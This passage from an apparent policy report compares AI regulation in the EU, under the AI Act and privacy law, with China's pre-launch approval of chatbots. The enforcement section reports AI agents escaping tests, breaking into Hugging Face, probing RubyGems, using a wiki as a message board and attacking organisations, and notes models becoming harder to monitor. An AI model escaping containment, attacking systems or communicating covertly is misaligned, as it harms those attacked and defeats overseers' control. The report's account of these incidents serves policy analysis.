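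The EU threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's order. The European Commission estimated that training a model that reached it would cost tens of millions of euros, and expected it to affect only a handful of companies. Unlike the American threshold, the European one was low enough to cover models already in use. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4.

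A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will pass it. Because developers plan their computing needs before training, the notice can be due months before launch. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission may reject that argument, but the developer can release the model before the Commission decides.

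Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also protect the model and its hardware against attack, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". These obligations go beyond disclosure, so a developer that published an honest report about a dangerous model but did little to make it safer could still be breaking the law.

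### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

The Act does not specify how much testing is enough or what level of risk is acceptable. Independent experts supplied much of this detail in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and one on safety and security for those with systemic risk.

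Developers must meet the Act's obligations whether or not they sign the voluntary code of practice. A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies. Article 55, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, requires a developer that does not sign to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The code therefore has more legal weight than the promises companies made to the White House in 2023, although much of its content is similar.

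Under the safety chapter, a company first writes a framework describing how it will judge risks and what level it will accept. The framework must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Then, for each new model, the company writes a report that describes its tests and safeguards and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company normally includes reports from independent outside evaluators.

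A company must give the AI Office this model report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the code allows it to supply an interim report at launch and the full one up to 15 business days later. The code also sets deadlines for initial incident reports, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for some other harms.

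More than 20 companies had signed the code of practice by 1 August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which France and Germany had wanted to protect, signed too. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer had signed by then.

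### One model's path to the market

Suppose an American developer that has signed the code begins training a model on 1 September 2026 and plans to offer it to Europeans as a hosted service on Monday 1 March 2027. The developer knows from its plans that training will take more than 10²⁵ operations, so it must notify the Commission by 15 September. It spends the following months training and testing the model, applying its framework to the results and preparing the documents.

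On the morning of 1 March, the developer publishes the summary of its training data, gives business customers their documentation, sends the model report to the AI Office and opens the service. It can launch before anyone at the Commission has read the report. If the report is unfinished and the developer qualifies for the extension, it can launch with an interim version and send the rest by 22 March.

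The launch could still be delayed. If the developer's own tests showed a risk above the level set in its framework, the code would commit it to reducing that risk before going ahead. Outside evaluators might also need more time than the developer had planned. Either delay would be partly the result of EU law, but people outside the company might not hear of it. The Act had not visibly delayed any release by May 2026.

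The steps would be much the same if the developer let anyone download the model's weights, but a regulator that received its first full report on launch day could not recall the copies people had already made.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission's powers come in roughly ascending order of severity. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the relevant articles. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The developer must then provide access, which can include source code.

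Under Article 93, the Commission may request a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*). It can fine a company that refuses. Before making the request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the company, and the Commission can make any commitments the company offers binding. The Digital Services Act case over TikTok's Lite rewards programme ended in a similar way, with TikTok withdrawing the programme.

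The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Companies also risk fines for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

It is less clear whether the Commission can use these powers before a model is released. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could therefore contest an early evaluation. Even if it lost, Article 92 would not automatically stop a launch while the evaluation continued.

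*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, compares the EU's rules favourably with the American executive order of June 2026. The EU's powers to obtain access to models rest on a published law, whereas a classified threshold determines which models the American framework covers. Developers can read the European rules in advance and challenge decisions in court. But RUSI also notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, a problem that Britain's testers can partly avoid because they work with developers voluntarily.

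### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect just after a series of accidents. In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

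The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI from stealing their models, and how much access they gave outside evaluators. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

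On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. That day, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claims that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

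A week later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had not filed an incident report about RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the company had reported the Hugging Face attack, and suggests that it may be reading the phrase "serious incident" narrowly, which the Act leaves some room to do. Accounts differ on a third case, in which OpenAI's agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. Cornelißen writes that the Commission confirmed receiving a report about it, while Euractiv writes that OpenAI did not report it. The duty to report incidents is of limited use if outsiders cannot tell whether a company has complied.

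Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but by October the AI Office had found these insufficient and sent formal requests for more, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

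In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies. It had not announced a fine under these rules or an order restricting a model, so the EU's entry for first enforcement against a general-purpose model remains empty.

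The investigations may settle whether the Act covers what happens before release. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports the Commission's statement that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed out that the Act is product legislation, built around placing products on the market. He said there is no consensus on whether it covers models still in testing, even when they have affected real systems.

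Both positions have some support. The duty to notify the Commission can arise during training, which would make little sense if the Act were irrelevant until launch. But lawmakers exempted research, and a court may hesitate to fine a company for experimenting on an unreleased model. The answer could also affect release dates. If the Commission can investigate and demand safeguards during training, a developer may prefer to settle the Commission's concerns before launching, even though no rule requires permission.

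### Too slow, too heavy or too weak

More than five years passed between the proposal and the date when the Commission could start enforcing rules on models, and developers released several generations of models in that time. By contrast, in June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's models offline three days after launch. Part of the European delay was deliberate, because lawmakers gave companies time to prepare and experts time to write the code. The Commission can also adjust the computing threshold and the code without repeating the legislative process. It has less excuse for its slow investigation of incidents that companies disclosed in July.

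Meta and the companies that asked for a pause have complained that the rules burden European AI and discourage investment. Paperwork is a real cost for a start-up, but the expensive testing duties apply mainly to developers that can afford to spend tens of millions of euros on training. These duties also apply to American companies that sell in Europe, so the Act does not obviously favour Mistral's larger rivals. The complaint may become stronger as computing gets cheaper, because more companies will pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations with models that are no longer near the frontier. The Commission will need to raise the threshold if it wants to keep the heavier duties for the most advanced models.

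Safety groups think the Act is too weak in practice. The Future Society and two other organisations, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, wrote to EU leaders in autumn 2026 asking for full enforcement. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, they pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, responded to similar doubts by saying that the AI Office already has the powers it needs, but does not have enough political backing, resources and expertise to use them immediately.

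Benifei is probably right about models on the market. The Commission can examine a hosted model and have it withdrawn from a market of about 450 million people, which is a serious threat to any developer. But Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company could say it had shut down the offending model and was using another. The replacement could go on sale the same day if the developer had its documents ready.

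## European privacy regulators and delayed AI releases

Europeans have received several AI products weeks or months later than Americans, mostly because of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. The GDPR is much older than the AI Act and had been in force for 1,650 days when ChatGPT launched. Its drafters wrote it to cover almost any use of information about identifiable people, though they did not have chatbots in mind.

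### How a privacy law reaches a chatbot

The GDPR governs the processing of personal data, which includes collecting, storing and using it. The developer of a language model does this when it gathers training text from the web, much of which names or describes real people, and later when it receives what its users type. It needs a legal basis for each. The regulation lists six, of which three matter most here: the person's consent, a contract with the person, and the company's "legitimate interest", provided that the person's rights do not outweigh it.

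Consent and contract are little help as legal bases for training on web text, because a developer cannot ask everyone mentioned online for permission and many of those people have never signed up for its service. That leaves legitimate interest, which still requires the company to tell people what it is doing and let them object. European regulators did not publish a common view of how legitimate interest applies to training AI models until December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch.

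The GDPR also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services, even free ones, to people there. A company with a main office in the EU normally deals with a single lead regulator, which for most large American technology firms is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. In March 2023 OpenAI had no recognised European office, so any member state's regulator could act against it within that state.

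Article 58 lets these authorities limit or ban a company's processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. They have much less control over launches. A company must assess the risks before it starts high-risk processing, but it has to consult the regulator only if its own assessment finds that a high risk would remain despite its safeguards. The regulator then has eight weeks to reply, or 14 in complex cases.

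### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and, in some cases, their payment details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an inquiry after reading press reports of the bug, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March its president signed an urgent order against OpenAI, 120 days after ChatGPT's public release and 47 days before Sam Altman's US Senate hearing.

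*The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) sets out the Garante's four grounds for the order. OpenAI had not told users, or the people who appeared in its training data, what it did with their information. It had no proper legal basis for using that information in training. ChatGPT sometimes gave false answers about people, although the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. OpenAI's terms restricted the service to people aged 13 and over, but the company had no way of checking users' ages.

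The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it and banned the company from processing the data of people in Italy. ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy. The Decoder (2023) reported that Altman replied that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government.

OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April. Six days later the authority agreed to suspend the ban if the company met seven conditions by the end of the month. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) required OpenAI to:

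- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data in training, and show it to both new and existing users;
- let people object to the use of their data, including people who had never used ChatGPT;
- correct false information about people on request or, where that was technically impossible, erase it;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest instead;
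- ask users in Italy for their age and turn away minors.

Two further measures had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for proper age checks by 31 May.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). OpenAI had a new page explaining to users and non-users what data it used for training, the law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) wrote. The company had also added a form that let people anywhere in Europe keep their chats out of training, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

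OpenAI could do all this in 17 days because it changed the notices, forms and settings around ChatGPT and did not have to retrain the model. The order did not solve the problem of false answers, since the Garante accepted that correcting them might be impossible.

The Italian order was the first enforcement action against a frontier AI product, but it did not delay a release. ChatGPT had launched in Italy on the same day as elsewhere, and the Garante interrupted a service that people were already using.

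### The fine and the Court of Rome

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT came back. On 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month publicity campaign. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis before it began training, had not reported the March 2023 data breach to the Garante, and had not run the information campaign ordered that April.

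Rome's civil court, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), annulled the Garante's whole decision on 18 March 2026, ruling that the regulator no longer had the authority to make it. The Garante had opened formal proceedings in January 2024, and on 15 February the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's European establishment. The court held that the Garante should then have passed the case to Ireland. It did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

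The Garante had argued that it could keep the case because the infringements had ended before February 2024. Both sides relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities. The board had written that a change of establishment was "mainly" an issue for continuing infringements. The court concluded from the word "mainly" that the same rule could apply to finished ones. It added that the Garante's distinction would force judges to examine the nature of each infringement before they knew who was entitled to decide the case.

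*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the European Law Blog, calls the court's reasoning unpersuasive and warns of an enforcement gap around product launches. There seems to be such a gap in practice, even though the rules allow the Irish regulator to pursue a case that another authority hands over. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found that authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany had also opened investigations in 2023, but none had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period by March 2026. The Garante had not yet decided whether to appeal.

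The judgment affects fines more than release dates. The court noted that any national authority can still take provisional measures when it sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. OpenAI had asked the court to annul the fine and the publicity campaign, not the order that took ChatGPT offline in 2023.

The Garante blocked another chatbot on 30 January 2025, when it banned the Chinese company DeepSeek from processing Italians' data. DeepSeek had released its R1 model ten days earlier, and had replied to the authority's questions by denying that European law applied to it. The ban was still in force in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. It covers DeepSeek's hosted service, but Italians can still download R1's weights and run the model themselves.

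### Bard, Meta AI and Grok

Google's chatbot Bard (now called Gemini) was probably the first frontier AI product that a government delayed. Google opened it in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023 and in about 180 countries on 10 May, but not in the EU. In mid-June the Irish privacy regulator said that Google had recently told it of plans to launch in the EU that week. It said the launch would not go ahead because it had not received a detailed briefing or a risk assessment. Facebook had delayed the EU launch of its dating service in 2020 for the same reason.

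Bard reached the EU on 13 July, 114 days after its American launch. Only the last month of that delay is clearly due to the Irish privacy regulator. Before June, Google may have been preparing to comply with European law, but it was also adding languages to Bard, which worked in only three in May. The regulator said that Google had improved its explanations to users and their privacy controls before the EU launch. Google also agreed to report back after three months.

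Meta's dispute with the Irish regulator began over its plan to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe, starting on 26 June 2024. The campaign group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries, and on 14 June Meta agreed to the regulator's request to pause. It began training on the posts on 27 May 2025, 335 days later than planned. By then, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, Meta had introduced clearer notices and an easier way to object. It had also agreed to remove identifying details from the data and filter the models' output.

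Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, had been available in the United States since September 2023. When Meta paused training on European posts, it said that without them it could offer Europeans only a second-rate product, and so could not launch the chatbot in Europe for the time being. But it launched a text-only version in the EU on 20 March 2025, more than two months before it started training on those posts. Meta could probably have released something similar earlier. Both regulators and Meta's own choices contributed to the 540-day gap between the two launches.

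Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Meta also paused training on British posts in June 2024. In September it announced that it would resume the training, and Meta AI began to reach British users in October, five months before it reached the EU.

Meta also withheld some downloadable models. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. The licences for the multimodal models in Llama 3.2 and for Llama 4 exclude companies based in the EU. These licences mainly deter businesses that worry about being sued.

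The Irish regulator's case over Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, restricted the chatbot's training data but did not visibly delay a release. In May 2024 Musk's social network X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. The regulator made an urgent application to the Irish High Court in August, which Cross-Border Data Forum calls the first time that a lead authority had used such powers over AI. X suspended the processing within days and made the commitment permanent in September, but the commitment covered only posts that X had processed between 7 May and 1 August and did not prevent training on later ones. xAI launched Grok-2 on 13 August, while the case was still open.

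The table compares American and EU launch dates for Bard, Meta AI, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's video generator Sora.

| Product | US launch | EU launch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 114 days |
| Meta AI | 27 September 2023 | 20 March 2025 | 540 days |
| Claude 3 Opus, web version | 4 March 2024 | 14 May 2024 | 71 days |
| Sora | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 81 days |

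### GovAI's count of 375 releases

These cases attracted attention because the products were late, so they are a poor guide to how often regulation delays a release. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is more systematic. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It records whether each model reached the EU and Britain later than the United States, or not at all, and gives the most likely reason, based on public sources.

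Researchers found that companies had delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in Britain. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in Britain. They tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 of 68 cases. Data protection law, particularly its rules on training with personal data, seemed to be the main regulatory obstacle. Releases involving images, audio or live video faced more difficulty than text releases.

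The researchers apparently reached the figure of 68 by counting delays in the two markets separately. Eleven per cent of 375 releases is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which makes 67, or 68 allowing for rounding. A model that arrived late in both markets would then count twice. On that basis, 68 of 750 possible delays (375 releases in two markets) occurred, or about 9%.

GovAI attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. The published summary gives no cause for the remaining three. Regulation would be the main cause in 82% of cases if none of those three were regulatory, and in 87% if all of them were.

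GovAI also checked how long each market waited for the best model available, as ranked by Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Britain never had to wait. The EU waited once, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, which arrived 71 days late. Developers in the EU could use the same model through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day, so the obstacle was probably running a consumer service, not the model's capabilities. The EU's wait for the Claude website itself was longer than 71 days, since Anthropic had opened it to Americans and Britons in July 2023, ten months before it admitted people in the EU.

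### How far to trust the count

The study's main weakness is that companies rarely publish their reasons for a delay, and those that do may have a motive for blaming regulation. Meta, which had the highest rate of delays, was also campaigning for looser European rules. The study could also miss delays that regulation did cause, because a company that needed another month for legal review might announce a later date without mentioning the review.

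Because the study measures delay against the American launch, it would record no delay if a company held back a model everywhere while it dealt with European law. The headline percentages also count a release that arrived a week late the same as one that never arrived. The data cover only four companies and leave out DeepSeek and xAI, both of which had serious disputes with European privacy regulators.

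Comparing the EU with Britain is more informative because their privacy laws are broadly similar. GovAI suggests that the EU had more delays because its regulators enforced the law more aggressively and were slower to explain how it applied to language models. This could be right even though the only fine over ChatGPT's launch did not survive in court, as Cross-Border Data Forum found. The fine came almost two years after the launch, whereas the Garante's ban took effect at once. A company choosing a launch date would reasonably worry more about another ban, or an urgent court case like the one against X, than about a fine.

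Delays became less common. GovAI found none in the first five months of 2026 among models released to the general public, although companies offered a few specialised models only to selected organisations. By then, regulators had clarified some of the rules and companies had expanded their legal teams. The researchers think US national security measures may have become the greater barrier for Europeans.

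The study is much less informative about the AI Act. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the researchers had found no strong evidence that the Act delayed releases. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them, so the finding does not rule out delays after August 2026.

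### What users gained and lost

Some of the gains have lasted. People can object to the use of their data, and OpenAI extended one of Italy's requested controls to all of Europe. Meta did not train on its users' posts for almost a year, and then gave them a better way to refuse. This was worthwhile because an objection is most useful before training, and removing one person's information from a finished model is much harder.

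Other changes did less for users. Italy's first age check relied on users to state their real age. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that developers respond to local law with separate regional policies, extra sections and supplementary documents. OpenAI, for example, has a privacy policy specifically for Europe. Such documents are useful to regulators and lawyers, but few users are likely to read them.

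The Cross-Border Data Forum argues that OpenAI and its rivals would not have set up European offices, appointed data protection officers or published European policies voluntarily. That may be too strong, because OpenAI wanted to sell to European businesses, which would have asked for much of this anyway, though probably later. The changes OpenAI made in Italy within a month are better evidence of what a regulator can achieve.

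The drawbacks are harder to measure. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied programmers who used GitHub, a site for sharing code, during the Italian ban. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools that bypass internet blocks rose, which suggests that some people went back to ChatGPT.

An article in Fortune (2025) argued that delays to Sora, Gemini and Apple's AI features were putting Europe at a disadvantage in AI. Privacy law is not the only obstacle. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, and Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, names that law and the AI Act among the reasons companies most often give for delays. How much an ordinary user loses depends on what else is available. Europeans waiting for Bard could use ChatGPT, and those waiting for Meta AI had several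 alternatives. A company that had built its product on Meta's image models had a more serious problem, because the licence gave no date for European access.

None of these delays gave anyone time to test whether a model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The regulators were protecting personal data, and the GDPR gave them no general mandate to assess a model's other risks. A developer could satisfy all of Italy's conditions with a model that Britain's AI Security Institute would consider dangerous.

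Britain's experience suggests that regulators can get privacy improvements without delaying a launch. Jameson reports in *Mind the gap* that in October 2026 the Information Commission, Britain's privacy regulator, announced data protection commitments from the largest model developers. By then, British users had been using most of these companies' chatbots for years. But they had gone without the promised improvements during that time, and the companies had already done some of the work for the EU.

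John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Markeviciute that policymakers should consider delayed access when they design and apply AI rules. Companies can also reduce the delays. Google told the Irish regulator about Bard's launch only shortly beforehand and without a detailed risk assessment. If it had sent the assessment in March, when it opened Bard in Britain, the regulator could have asked for the same changes while Google was still adding European languages.

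## China's approval of AI services before public launch

China is the only major market where developers generally need a regulator's approval before opening a chatbot to the public. That regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), also polices online content. It published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023, 132 days after ChatGPT's launch. The final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, followed in July and took effect on 15 August, 258 days after the launch. The EU took 976 days to reach the same stage. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, so the rules mainly affected Chinese companies building their own chatbots.

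### The platform campaign and the first algorithm rules

Chinese platforms always had to remove political content, and the authorities blocked Facebook and YouTube in 2009. But for years regulators interfered much less with how companies such as Alibaba and Tencent competed, lent money or used personal data. That changed in November 2020, when regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. In April 2021 the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. In July the CAC ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after its parent company listed in New York.

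When the campaign began, Tencent's WeChat had been open for almost ten years and Alibaba's shopping site Taobao for seventeen. Except on content, China was about as late to regulate its platforms as Western governments were to regulate theirs, although it acted more harshly once it started. The campaign dealt mostly with services that were already running.

Rules on recommendation algorithms followed on 1 March 2022. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun, platforms had to let users switch off personalised recommendations and could not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Services that could influence public opinion also had to file details of their algorithms with the CAC within ten working days after launch, which made the filing requirement a disclosure rule.

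The CAC and two ministries issued a second set of rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. These rules extended the filing duty to synthetic images, audio and text from January 2023. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, credits face-swapping apps and investigative journalism with shaping China's approach. The CAC already had a filing system and a legal vocabulary when chatbots became popular, which probably explains much of its speed.

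### How filing became approval

The April 2023 draft would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before serving the public. The final text requires this only of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in the translation archived by AGORA, requires these providers to carry out an assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. Read literally, Article 17 adds little to the older duty to file soon after launch.

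In practice the CAC became stricter than the written rules. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024. For public chatbots, their accounts support the scholar Matt Sheehan, who had written that regulators withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Angela Huyue Zhang, another scholar, had written that many companies only had to register their assessments with local offices. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) also classes the Chinese system as approval before market entry, and points out that parts of the procedure have no explicit legal basis.

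A company with a new chatbot normally starts with the older algorithm filing, which it completes online and which lawyers regard as largely a formality. It then prepares a second filing for the model itself, which includes a security self-assessment, the user agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

The company also creates accounts that let the provincial CAC office, or possibly a contractor, test the model before launch. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. The case then goes to the national CAC. Sources differ on whether every province runs its own tests first or some only forward the documents. Mercedes-Benz went through both stages with its in-car assistant in 2025. The city of Beijing recommended the model, and several national authorities then reviewed it, according to the Beijing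 Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025).

The CAC publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company cannot really fail, because it can always change its model and try again, but some may keep trying for a long time. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in the country and estimated that about 45% had completed the filing. The CAC was not necessarily holding back the rest, since academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to open them to the public.

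### The tests

A national standard has set detailed pass marks since 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the full text. Compliance is formally only recommended, but Pi and colleagues describe the standard as the benchmark for model filings in practice. The table shows its main numerical tests and the smallest sample allowed for each.

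| What testers check | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type | 96% acceptable | 160 |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 100 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused | 15 |

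A developer also has to check each source of training data, such as a website, and exclude it if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". The last test in the table includes questions that a model should answer about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a developer can't pass the other tests by making its chatbot refuse anything that sounds political.

On paper, these requirements are stricter than anything in the EU's code of practice, which lets each company choose its own level of acceptable risk, but they may be looser in practice. CSET's editors doubt that the CAC can enforce the more demanding parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly. Pi and colleagues are unsure whether officials can verify such detailed submissions.

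### Exemptions and downloadable weights

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. A laboratory can therefore train a model, a bank can use one internally, and a developer can launch abroad without filing. The exemption is less reliable for business products. Bit Wise heard that officials sometimes applied the full procedure to services intended only for companies. An app that simply calls a model already on the CAC's list needs only a shorter registration with the local office.

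Foreign services have no such easy route. The law firm Covington (2023) reported in August that Chinese app stores had removed several generative AI apps, many of which relied on services outside China.

The Interim Measures regulate services, so a developer that only publishes a model's weights does not appear to need approval, but someone who uses those weights to run a public chatbot in China does. AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a company that helps foreign firms enter the market, advises that independently deploying or fine-tuning an open-source model probably requires the full filing. The CAC can control who offers DeepSeek's R1 to the Chinese public, but it has no comparable control over who downloads it. This gap is serious for containing a dangerous model but matters much less for controlling what ordinary users read.

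### Ernie Bot

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, demonstrated its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023. It first opened the service to invited users and some business customers, then to the general public on 31 August, 168 days after the demonstration.

Baidu itself caused some of that wait. It relied on recorded demonstrations at the March event, which suggested that the product was not ready for everyone, and it moved to a newer underlying model in June. Offering a chatbot to the whole country also required a lot of computing power. Baidu does not appear to have published when it applied for approval.

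The Interim Measures were in force for only the last 16 of the 168 days, but the draft had been public since 11 April, and a company that expected to submit its chatbot to the CAC would have been unwise to open it to everyone first. SenseTime, Baichuan and Zhipu AI opened their chatbots on the same day as Baidu. Four companies are unlikely to have finished their products simultaneously, so the CAC almost certainly determined the final date. Approval may have delayed Baidu by anything from about two weeks to 142 days, the time between the draft and the public opening.

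The Decoder lists Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance in the first group that the CAC approved. *Another 14 AI Large Models in Third Batch Registered With Regulator* (林, 2024) reports that the second group followed in November and the third, with 14 models, in January 2024. A company that narrowly missed one group could be delayed by two months or more, however good its model was.

### More services, shorter waits

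The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) soon began accepting far more services. In February 2024 the authorities dropped some of the strictest security requirements from a draft industry standard, according to The Diplomat (2024). The totals below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the CAC's most recent notice of filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The 2023 figure is the 2024 total minus the services added that year.

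| Date | Services filed nationally | Added since the previous date | Apps registered locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | 64 | Not available |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 238 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 446 | 435 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 497 | 955 |

Most of these are not frontier models. The list includes carmakers' assistants and tools for particular industries, and one company can file several services.

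The Interim Measures set no deadline for the CAC's decision. At a press conference in Beijing in February 2026, officials said individual guidance for applicants had cut the city's average filing time from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press (2026). A company could shorten the wait between finishing a chatbot and launching it by applying while still improving it, but officials need a working model to test.

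The system also expanded to cover new products. Since September 2025 providers have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, visibly and in the file's metadata. Separate rules for AI companions and other services that imitate human relationships took effect in July 2026. That month the CAC announced the first seven filings for generative AI that runs on phones, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly review. The review also reported that the first stage of an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. That number suggests that many companies launch without completing the procedure, or break the rules afterwards. A comprehensive AI law has been in the government's legislative plan since 2023, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that China had not enacted one, and that the existing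 rules do not cover AI agents.

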